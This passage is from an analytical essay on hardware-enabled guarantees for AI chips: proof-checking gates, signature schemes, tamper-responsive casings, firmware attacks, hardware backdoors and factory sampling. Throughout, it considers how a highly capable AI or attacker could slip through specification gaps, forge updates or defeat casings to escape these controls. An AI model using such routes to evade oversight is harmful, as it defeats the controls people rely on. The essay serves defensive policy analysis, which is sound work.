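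The capability an attacker needs therefore depends on the rule. If the overseers want only that a program stays within its memory and stops on time, the specification can express exactly that, leaving no gap for an attacker at any level. A loosely written rule about consequences could fail against level 1, because spotting an omission may take only ordinary ingenuity and the attacker can keep trying. If leading specialists wrote such a rule, finding what they missed probably takes level 2 or above.

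This failure grows with the attacker's capability, without an upper limit, because the specification omits things its authors didn't know or couldn't express, and a more capable attacker will know more of them. A level 4 AI might use a physical or social effect that no person has thought of, and even a flawless checker would accept the AI's proof.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

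Tegmark and Omohundro claim that any unproved safety property can be violated. This claim rests on Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, a different result from his incompleteness theorem. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which the axioms are true. By the completeness theorem, every sentence that is true in all models of the axioms can be proved from them. So if a safety property has no proof, some model violates it.

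The model that violates the property might not be the machine in question. If the axioms state only that a chip has some memory and follows certain instructions, the violation may occur in a different chip that fits the same description. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle engineers could list every state of one particular chip and every step from one state to the next. Every model of the axioms would then be an exact copy of that chip, and the argument would be valid: either the property has a proof or the chip can violate it.

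But even the shortest such proof may be far too long to store or send to a gate. A memory of one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A clever argument often covers them all in a few lines, but one may not exist. Gumbau Mezquita sets out the standard results. A program can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe by searching all its states, but the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, which almost certainly means that no method stays fast as the systems grow. Whether a property holds across all finite systems is undecidable, so no program can answer that question in general.

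There may also be a violation that nobody could ever find. Suppose a device opens for anyone who supplies the right 128-bit key. The statement "no input from an outsider can open this device" is false, because one of the 2^128 possible inputs does open it. The device therefore has a flaw by Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, but a superintelligent AI that can only guess would almost certainly never find the key. Tegmark and Omohundro claim only that a powerful AI "may well find" the way in. With that qualification, their argument gives a good reason to prefer systems with proofs, but it doesn't show that a system without one will be breached.

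At the opposite extreme, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can verify a truly general AI as safe. The central theorem is that no verifier can be always right, always able to reach a decision, and fast. A gate escapes this result because it doesn't have to decide every case and can turn away some safe programs. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the strategies that work by giving something up. The paper also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. A gate can require a new proof for each modified version, but this would be a heavy burden on any system that changes constantly, as a neural network does during training.

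### Training a network before anyone can prove it safe

Developers train a neural network by running it and adjusting it slightly, an enormous number of times. Nobody knows exactly which network will result until training ends. An early reviewer of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal concluded that it would make training new AI on high-end chips impossible, because the chips would not run a network without a safety proof. This is a problem for the proposal, which relies on neural networks to discover knowledge.

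The reviewer also suggested avoiding this problem by first proving something about the training run and leaving the network's behaviour until later. The specification could require that no information about the network leaves the run, except to the program trying to prove the network safe. This rule concerns how data moves inside one system, so nobody has to model the outside world to write it. It would still make development harder, because developers could not experiment with the network to find out why a proof attempt failed. The rule would also have to cover physical signals such as power use and timing, which an ordinary description of software leaves out.

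FlexHEG could enforce a much weaker rule, such as a cap on computation, which training runs could easily meet. But the chip counts operations the same way whatever the network is learning, so staying under the cap provides no evidence about how the finished network will behave. The reviewer guessed that a real requirement for proofs would pause AI progress for 1 to 10 years, and could not say whether successful proofs or failed enforcement would end the pause.

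### Whether AI help comes too late

Claim C5 was that AI will help with verification too late. Omohundro, replying to Dickson, cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents produced it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

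AI is still at level 1 in most desk work, so expert proof-writing arrived well before general superintelligence. Dickson conceded that AI would get good at finding proofs, and it has. An untrusted AI could therefore probably supply the proofs for a gate wherever someone has written a clear specification.

The two proofs are much weaker evidence about specifications, because mathematicians had settled what both theorems mean before any AI started work. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. Nobody can write a comparable line for "this DNA sequence is harmless".

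Dickson's point that experts have already spent millions of hours modelling the world is now somewhat weaker, because ten thousand copies of an AI working around the clock would put in a million hours in just over four days. But much of the human effort went into experiments, such as slicing and scanning brain tissue, which the copies can't do by reasoning alone. C5 is therefore most convincing for rules that depend on new measurements of the world. It is weak for rules about software or a chip, whose designers already have a complete description of what they want to verify.

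### Keys that nobody can guess and assumptions that nobody has proved

An attacker who can forge the overseers' signature does not need to get an invalid proof past the checker, because a forged update can replace the specification with one that every action satisfies. Stealing the overseers' signing key would have the same effect.

Some cryptographic limits apply to any attacker, however intelligent. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. If an attacker can only guess, 10^30 attempts have about a 3 in a billion chance of finding the key. A billion machines that each tried a trillion keys per second would take about 32 years to make those attempts. A large quantum computer could search all the keys in roughly 2^64 steps. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method of blind search does substantially better, and doubling the key length cancels the quantum computer's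 advantage.

A simple gate could rely on this limit alone. Suppose an authority loads each chip with 120 random 128-bit codes, one for each month of a ten-year life, and the chip stops at the end of every month until it receives the next code. The codes fill less than two kilobytes, and because they are random, no discovery in mathematics would help anyone predict them. But the chip stores the codes, so anyone who could read its memory could keep it running for ten years. Anyone who copied the authority's list could do the same for every chip.

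Public-key signatures avoid storing the secret in the chip. The authority signs messages with a private key, and the chip holds only a public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. However, the public key determines the private key, and the only protection is that computing the private key from the public one seems to take too long. Nobody has proved this for any public-key scheme, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open question in computer science.

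In late 2026, results from AI gave cryptographers reasons to re-examine such assumptions. One of these assumptions concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several new standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. For efficiency, they use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

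The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This grows far more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2^n from 2^256 to 2^512, but raises n^(log₂ n) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

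The constants are so large that CIRG estimates the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. Earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far from practical. Both standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which steeply increases the number of operations the attack needs.

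ML-DSA matters more for gates because it produces signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that some systems already use it to sign software, and advises users to change nothing for now because a mistake in a hurried switch is the greater risk. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, though nobody knows whether the improvements will reach the sizes people use. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

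In another AI result that CIRG mentions, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Researchers have used the refutation in attacks on lattice cryptography that need no quantum computer and run in slightly less than exponential time. Many other results had relied on the hypothesis, so its refutation is a reason to be less confident in assumptions that have long been accepted.

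The US government has also warned of unpublished discoveries. In a joint statement on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new and valid discovery, unrelated to the lattice work. He expected its use to remain "the domain of national security" and out of the reach of criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted on 4 December that the government had not named the algorithms and that, as far as he understood, the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy.

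These results put AI at level 2 or higher in finding new attacks on cryptography, but the published lattice attack is useless in practice at every level today. Even a much better version would need a large quantum computer, so using it would depend on physical reach. If the British official is right, the secret discovery takes the resources of a state, which would put it at about level 3, but outsiders can't check this. Nobody knows whether a level 4 AI would find a practical way to forge signatures under the new standards. There may be none, in which case greater intelligence would not help.

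The uncertainty is especially serious for hardware that has to last ten years or more. If a gate accepts only one signature scheme, anyone who breaks that scheme can forge updates for every chip of that design with almost no extra work per chip. Claim P5, that imperfect gates deter enough, would then fail for all those chips at once. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A gate could require two signatures on every update, one based on lattices and one based only on hash functions (functions that condense a file into a short fingerprint), so that a forger would have to break both schemes.

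CIRG also recommends designs that let engineers replace a broken scheme quickly. In a gate, the replacement arrives as an update, which the chip has to verify with the signature schemes it already has. An attacker who can forge those signatures before the real update arrives can send their own update first.

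## The sealed device: firmware, tampering and self-disablement

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to alter the chip that checks it. That chip also holds the keys, and its owner can run programs on it, take it out of its rack or send it to a laboratory. In the flexHEG design, a guarantee processor applies the rules, an "interlock" routes all data past that processor, and a secure enclosure blocks physical access to both.

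### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor is a small computer with its own clock, random number generator and protected memory for keys. Petrie and Aarne want it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell AI chip. It could then recompute a random sample of the AI chip's results and compare them with what the chip reported. Because the processor is small and separate, its designers can publish everything about it without revealing the AI chip maker's trade secrets. A cautious buyer could install three from different manufacturers and have the device act only when at least two of them agree.

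A guarantee processor that only monitors the AI chip from the side might receive false readings. The interlock prevents this by being the only way for data and instructions to enter the chip, so the guarantee processor can inspect or block the traffic without trusting the AI chip or knowing how it works inside. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it.

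The computing power an interlock needs depends on how much data passes through it. For Nvidia's H100 chip, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11% of its computing power. Encrypting the fast links to neighbouring chips would take 3%, and encrypting the slower route to the wider network would take 0.5%. They think outside developers should start with that slower route's network card, which companies such as Amazon already replace with their own. But traffic among the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large racks travels over separate links, so an interlock on the network card can't monitor it.

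Suppose the rule limits the computation behind any one model to 10^26 operations. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each chip has done. When a new list arrives, the interlock keeps the larger figure for each chip, which avoids counting the same work twice. For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's interlock records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. If the chips shared only running totals, A would add the 3,000 received from B to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

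A developer might still split a large training run into several smaller ones and feed the result of each into the next as if it were ordinary data. The interlock could therefore refuse outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it or someone could show that it was at least three months old. To reach 10^27 operations, the developer would need ten runs, with a total of 27 months of waiting between them.

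### Remote attacks on the firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the guarantee processor. An attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to send the device an input that makes it break its own rules. This attack requires almost nothing but skill. The attacker needs no physical access beyond a way to send the device data, and can search for the flaw in a copy of the published code. An input that works on one chip will probably work on every chip with the same firmware.

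Two standard protections restrict which firmware a chip runs. Secure boot allows only firmware that carries a valid signature. Rollback protection rejects any version numbered lower than the minimum stored in the chip's protected memory, so an owner can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Neither protects against a flaw in the current version.

AI models were finding serious flaws in widely used software by late 2026. In October, for example, security researchers used them to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

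People still had to check the models' work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, notes that Anthropic employed professional security contractors to validate every bug report from its Claude Mythos Preview model. The need for human checking matters less to an attacker, who can test each supposed flaw on a private copy and discard the ones that don't work. Discoveries like the PHP flaws suggest that AI is at about level 2 at this work.

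Guarantee processor firmware should be a much harder target than PHP. It can be small, and engineers can prove properties of it, as they did for seL4. Petrie and Aarne say Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of the small processors already inside its AI chips. Where a proof covers the whole firmware, a remote attacker at any level has to look for something the proof leaves out, such as information that leaks through timing. As with the proof checker, defenders can run the same AI search first. For simple rules, careful engineering could therefore make the firmware safe even from a far more capable attacker. A guarantee processor that has to interpret complicated AI workloads will need more code, which will be much harder to prove correct.

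If a flaw gets through, the defenders have to deliver a fix to an owner who may not want it. In the flexHEG design, a chip stops working unless it installs an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. An owner who knows about a flaw can exploit it until the next deadline, even if the fix comes out the same day. A shorter interval would reduce this time but burden operators, especially those who keep their chips off the internet. If the flaw also lets the owner switch off the deadline, the fix may never reach that chip.

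### Seals, sensors and keys made from the casing

Physical attacks require possession of the device, time alone with it, laboratory equipment and skilled people. The secure enclosure must make such attacks fail or leave traces.

A tamper-evident casing lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has opened it. Numbered seals, locks and cameras can provide this evidence, and nuclear inspectors already use them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting these methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, although attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. Such evidence is enough to deter an owner who wants to cheat secretly, but it will not stop a government that has decided to break a treaty openly.

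A tamper-responsive casing acts during the attack. In a typical design, the wall contains a fine mesh of conductors, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts the mesh. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and unusual temperatures, and a battery keeps them working when the device has no external power. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys (zeroisation). It can no longer decrypt its stored data or sign statements that it has followed the rules.

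But an owner who wants only the computing power might not care about the keys. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe ways for a device to disable its AI chip permanently. Chip designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the circuits. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently when a high voltage is applied. The chip would work only while the antifuses stayed open. For chips that already exist, the casing could store enough electrical charge to burn out essential parts.

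Another approach is to store no key. A physically unclonable function produces a key by measuring small random differences that arise in manufacturing. If the device measures its own casing, anyone who drills through it changes the measurement and destroys the key, even if the battery is dead.

This has weaknesses too. Producing the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in about a millisecond, so a fast attack might succeed before the device detects it. The key must also be present in ordinary circuits while the device uses it. Losing the key disables the AI chip only if the key unlocks something the chip needs, such as its firmware. If every chip uses the same firmware, one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak it, and every chip could then run without the key.

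### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

The sealed devices on the market protect small security processors that give off far less heat than an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. To find out how thick a casing could be, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, used the standard formula for heat passing through a wall:

temperature difference = (power ÷ area) × thickness ÷ conductivity

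A 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres behind 2 centimetres of copper runs about 42°C hotter than the outside of the copper. If the outside stays at 20°C, the chip reaches 62°C, which is acceptable. With 1,200 watts passing through the same area, the difference would be 73°C and the chip would reach 93°C. A chip with a larger surface would run cooler.

Copper is close to the best case. Ordinary plastic resin conducts heat about 2,000 times less well, so a layer of resin 0.01 millimetres thick blocks heat as much as the 2 centimetres of copper. A wall with sensors in it can go between the chip and its cooler only if it is extremely thin or uses unusual materials.

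The alternative is to put the cooler inside the casing, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through a metal foam with no straight path for a tool. Liquid could instead circulate in a closed loop inside the casing and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Both ideas are plausible, but engineers still have to turn them into a tested design.

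A larger casing, perhaps around a whole rack, is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around each chip, but it contains more parts that can fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If technicians have to open the casing for repairs, an attacker can disguise tampering as maintenance. Operators could seal in spare chips and never open the casing, but that costs more, and a single breach would still expose every chip inside.

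### What a proof about a casing would have to say

Tegmark and Omohundro hope for proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. It helps to write out what such a proof would claim. Let A be a set of attacks. For each attack a in A, let D(a) be the time before the sensors detect it and R(a) the time before the attacker reads the key, both counted from the start of the attack. Let E be the time the device takes to erase the key. The casing protects the key against A if:

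D(a) + E < R(a) for every a in A

If detection takes 2 milliseconds and erasure takes another 3, the key is safe from an attack that needs 10 milliseconds but not from one that needs 4.

Engineers can list every possible input to a digital circuit, but they can't list every possible attack on a casing. An attacker could use any tool, temperature or kind of radiation, from any angle, and the walls vary slightly from one unit to the next. The engineers therefore have to choose which attacks to include in A, and the proof doesn't cover the rest. They also have to decide how sensitive to make the sensors, because more sensitive ones catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

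These difficulties explain why *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is much more hopeful about verifying logic than about verifying physical defences, whose design it calls a much less established science than cryptography. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of the problem. They propose treating a physical device as approximately a computation, then proving a limit on the approximation's error.

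A proof for a stated set of attacks would still be useful, because a buyer would know which tools and speeds the casing can withstand. But it would fall well short of claim P3, that tampering can be provably detected whatever the attacker does. A level 4 AI with a laboratory would look for physical effects that nobody had thought to include in A. Without a laboratory, it would have to rely on people willing to try its ideas.

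*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states that distrust each other could also put one casing inside another, with rival blocs designing and making different layers. Each bloc could then rely on its own layer, if the design leaves room for both layers and for cooling.

### How strong the best casings are

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. Its highest level, level 4, requires a device to detect attempts to penetrate its casing from any direction and respond by erasing its secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with that rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about how its casings work.

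Nobody has publicly broken these four devices. That is only weak evidence of their strength, because an intelligence agency that could open one would have good reason to keep it secret. A device can also fail with its casing intact. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device through its software, although the device had the top rating of its day.

The flexHEG designers have become more pessimistic about whether the casings can withstand attacks by states. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best casings. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states likely can, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. Both statements are expert judgements, not test results. The cost matters because claim P5, that imperfect gates deter enough, depends on it. Casings would still protect against mass conversion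 of chips if an attack cost $1 million per chip, but not if it cost $1,000.

On present evidence, opening the best casings takes level 3 skill, a laboratory and skilled technicians. AI could supply some of the expertise that a smaller group lacks, but it would learn slowly from devices that erase themselves.

Most AI chips have much weaker physical protection. Many processors offer a trusted execution environment, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated area that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for computation. This is meant to protect the data even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine's software. The processor can also sign a statement about what it is running, called an attestation. The guide repeats one vendor's description of such products as "tamper-proof against physical access", but Nvidia doesn't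 claim that its version resists sophisticated physical tampering.

Three academic results from autumn 2025 contradict the vendor's description:

| Result | Equipment cost | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Brief physical access to the server | Exposed protected data on Intel processors and undermined attestation on AMD ones |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Extracted the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation |
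| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's operating system | Extracted attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, and allowed false attestation for Nvidia chips |

Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what these products are meant to prevent. Finding the attacks took specialists, so it was roughly level 2 work, but someone less skilled could probably repeat them. A gate that relied only on such features might stop a remote user but would give little protection against the server's owner.

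### Triggering self-destruction on purpose

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that destructive responses to tampering make physical attacks less rewarding, since a thief who opens the casing ends up with a useless chip. They also warn that an adversary could trigger the response deliberately to deny the owner the use of the hardware. A rival state or a saboteur may want to do this.

A remote attack would be the worst case. If a message could trigger self-destruction, a single firmware flaw might let an attacker destroy every chip of one design within minutes. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose making the tamper sensors and their response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no command can reach them. If engineers maintain that separation, it prevents the remote attack, but it doesn't protect against someone who can change the physical conditions around the chips.

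Accidents could also be expensive. If each chip averages one false alarm every thousand years, a data centre with 100,000 chips will lose about 100 a year. In the 2024 flexHEG design, losing both mains and battery power also triggers the tamper response, so poor maintenance could destroy working chips.

Designers can limit the damage by matching the response to the threat. Erasing the keys may be enough where inspectors can visit, and an authority could issue new keys after a false alarm. Permanent destruction makes more sense where an owner might openly seize the hardware, but those owners also have the most reason to fear that somebody else will trigger it. For dangerous laboratories, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest destroying chemicals or biological material after an intrusion, though a false alarm could wipe out legitimate research.

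### What exists and what the law requires

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes the closest practical counterpart to a flexHEG device, a facility that runs finished AI models and protects them at Security Level 5, the level meant to defend against top-priority state attackers. The design strictly separates the system's parts and connects some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would formally verify the rules for communication between parts, and each component would have only the features it needs.

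RAND concludes that such centres can be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach Security Level 5. The change is probably due in part to the strict limits on what the centres can do, since they have little connection to the outside world, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges interested organisations to start detailed design and prototypes.

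This approach avoids the worst of the cooling problem, because the building's walls and guards provide much of the protection that a casing would. But RAND wants to stop outsiders and rogue insiders from stealing or altering a model that the owner wants to protect, whereas a flexHEG device has to enforce rules against its own owner, who may control the building, the guards and the cameras. International inspectors could narrow this difference, but only if the owner's government lets them in.

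FlexHEG is at an earlier stage. The 2024 team was building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, and did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a three-year programme costing about $30 million. The programme would aim for a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

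Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment could take 2 to 4 years if the parts are easy to integrate with existing hardware through a firmware update or an add-on. Building the protection into the AI chips themselves would be more secure but slower. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older, unprotected chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If one started in January 2027, protected chips would replace unprotected ones for the most advanced AI between late 2030 and late 2034. AI may shorten the design work, but factories would still need time to make the chips, and laboratories would need time to test the casings by attacking them.

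No country appears to require a guarantee processor or a tamper-responsive casing on AI chips. American export rules published in January 2025 would have required strong protection for advanced models in some foreign data centres, but the US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind them. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) was still calling for the government to set basic cyber and physical security standards for AI data centres. NIST published its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which offers basic recommendations, as a first public draft in July.

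The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to the largest AI data centres. The AI chips on sale in December 2026 have features such as secure boot and confidential computing, but none is known to come in a casing designed to resist tampering by its owner.

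## Designing and producing the gate without hidden flaws

A strong casing is little use if the chip inside it left the factory with a flaw. Dickson makes this point (claim C2) in the last of five limitations on formal verification, which is that a proof describes a design and the physical machine may not match it. In Dickson's example, a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't produce a harmful sequence. To confirm that the proof applies to that machine, a buyer would need its full specifications and would have to take it apart down to its smallest components. Dickson doubts that anyone could do this with complete accuracy, and adds that giving inspectors so much access would create security problems.

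Engineers usually prove things about the code that describes what a chip's circuits do at each tick of its clock, so a flaw can enter at any later step. Design software turns this code into a netlist, which lists the small standard circuits (cells) that the chip needs and the connections between them. Other software turns the netlist into a layout, a drawing of the position and shape of every component and wire. The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them like stencils to print the chip. A flaw can also be in the code from the start, if the specification doesn't rule it out.

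Chip makers already spend heavily on finding flaws, because they can't fix a finished circuit with a download. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million, and says verification often takes more than half of that. Serious flaws still get through. Sinkclose, disclosed in 2024, affects AMD processors going back to 2006. Most memory chips are vulnerable to Rowhammer, in which activity in one row of memory changes the data in neighbouring rows. Rowhammer comes from the physics of densely packed memory, so a correct proof about the chip's logic would miss it.

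### What it takes to plant a backdoor

A hardware backdoor is a deliberate flaw that lets anyone who knows its rare trigger condition get past a chip's protections. The chip behaves normally until that condition occurs. In a gate, a backdoor might make the proof checker accept anything.

Tegmark and Omohundro cite a "demonically clever" analogue backdoor that uses a hidden capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, added to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, and eventually the charge opens the backdoor. Digital verification treats every wire as either 0 or 1, so the description that engineers verify can't represent a slowly charging capacitor.

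Planting a backdoor takes expert skill in chip design. The change has to do something useful for the attacker, survive manufacturing and pass the maker's tests. The attacker also needs access to the chip's production, whether on the design team, at a company that supplies design software or ready-made circuits, in the factory, or at a firm that tests and assembles the devices. One way to get access is to bribe or deceive someone who already works there. The point of access determines how many chips the attacker can reach. A flaw in the design goes into every chip, while someone at an assembly plant can alter only the devices that pass through it.

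Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will notice a backdoor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes long-standing speculation that the NSA put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though outside experts could study both.

### Open designs, rival makers and watched factories

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to counter the hidden capacitor by protecting the factory and tracking each chip after it leaves. They also call for "Design for Transparency", which means building hardware so that available sensors are guaranteed to detect a certain level of physical change. They list this as a research problem, so nobody can yet use it to approve a chip.

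*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes more immediate proposals, starting with the design. Commercial security chips are a poor basis for a treaty because their makers work in a hurry, plan for weaker attackers and sell to buyers who can't judge the result. Open-source security hardware projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are a better starting point. States that distrust each other could also create a new design together and require each participant to justify its choices. A participant trying to hide a weakness would then need an innocent explanation that satisfied the others.

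If the states can't work together, two rival blocs could each design and make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. Doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the total. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need a casing that both sides trust. The device would also be less reliable, since either bloc could lock the other's devices by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

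This arrangement is hard to combine with building the guarantee processor into the AI chip itself. Petrie and Aarne note that building it in makes it harder for a thief to divert chips before anyone adds the processor, because the same mask prints both. But one factory then makes everything, so the blocs lose the protection of separate manufacture. Outside audits also become harder, although Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the processor in its own block of the chip and publishing that block's design.

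Under the proposals for the factory, manufacturing machines would print only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. The factory would have cameras, background checks on staff, and representatives of each major bloc on site at all times. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to testing centres at random. Devices would travel between sites in packaging that reveals tampering. Inspectors would take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, feed them unusual inputs, check that they disable themselves when tampered with, and image some of the chips in great detail to compare them with the design. Customers would receive a random selection of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

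To get a backdoor past these safeguards, an outsider would have to alter several machines without the overseers noticing, rig the random draw, control a testing centre and hope that the inspectors' sample missed the bad chips. *International Security Applications* judges this extremely difficult even for a few chips, and expects attackers to find it easier to tamper with devices after delivery. That seems right if the oversight works as described, but no international body runs a factory this way today. The proposal includes paying intelligence agencies to try to defeat the system, and it would be sensible to require that test before trusting it.

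### The odds of catching a bad chip

Suppose inspectors select each finished device with probability p, and n of the devices contain a backdoor. The chance that all n escape selection is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the inspectors select at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors sample 1 in 1,000 chips, the probability that they select at least one of n bad chips is 1 − 0.999^n. A footnote in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the same formula but describes it as the probability that they select none. For 1,000 bad chips, the footnote's figure of 63% is the probability of selecting at least one, and the probability of selecting none is 37%.

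The formula also assumes that the inspectors recognise the flaw in any bad chip they select. Thorough imaging is expensive, so the proposal allows inspectors to use it on only some of the sampled chips. If only imaging can reveal the backdoor, and inspectors image one sampled chip in ten, the effective rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

| Bad chips | Chance of a catch, imaging the whole sample | Chance of a catch, imaging a tenth of it |
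|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

Random allocation makes these odds much worse for an attacker who wants many chips. A company that buys 1% of a factory's output will receive about 1% of the bad chips, so to end up with 1,000 it would have to get about 100,000 bad chips through production. Even if inspectors imaged only a tenth of their sample and recognised the flaw in only a tenth of the bad chips they imaged, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

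A thief who needs only one compromised device to copy an AI model has much better odds. With the same 1% share of purchases, the thief could expect to receive one bad chip for every 100 planted. Even an inspector who imaged the whole sample would have only a 9.5% chance of catching any of those 100.

Sampling partly answers Dickson. A factory prints thousands of copies of a chip, and the attacker doesn't know which ones the inspectors will choose, so nobody has to dismantle the machine they are using. But sampling gives statistical evidence about a batch, which is weaker than the physical impossibility in claim P2. More sampling also doesn't help if the imaging equipment can't detect the altered feature, because it will miss that feature on every chip.

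Sampling also cannot detect a flaw in the approved design, because every chip will match that design. Attackers therefore have a strong reason to target design teams, which have recently begun using AI.

### How much of a chip AI can design

AI agents can now take a small chip from a written description to a finished layout without help. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent 219 words of requirements for a simple processor. The agent produced several versions in 12 hours, the best about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011. The processor was tiny, at roughly 0.003 square millimetres excluding its memory caches. Hsu (2026) completed a comparable project in 2 hours 34 minutes on one workstation, using a $200-a-month AI subscription.

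The designs soon got larger. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a newer version of the agent, which built an accelerator for language models in 80 hours, starting from a research paper and about a page of instructions. The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units and would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres. The agent fitted it onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small processor with memory and connections for other devices, which has 224,181 cells and covers 5.42 square millimetres. The agents that designed it fixed 12 recorded problems over 16 sessions, with no human help after the start, and the layout passed the standard physical checks. The processor runs at a slow 25 MHz, and no factory has made it yet.

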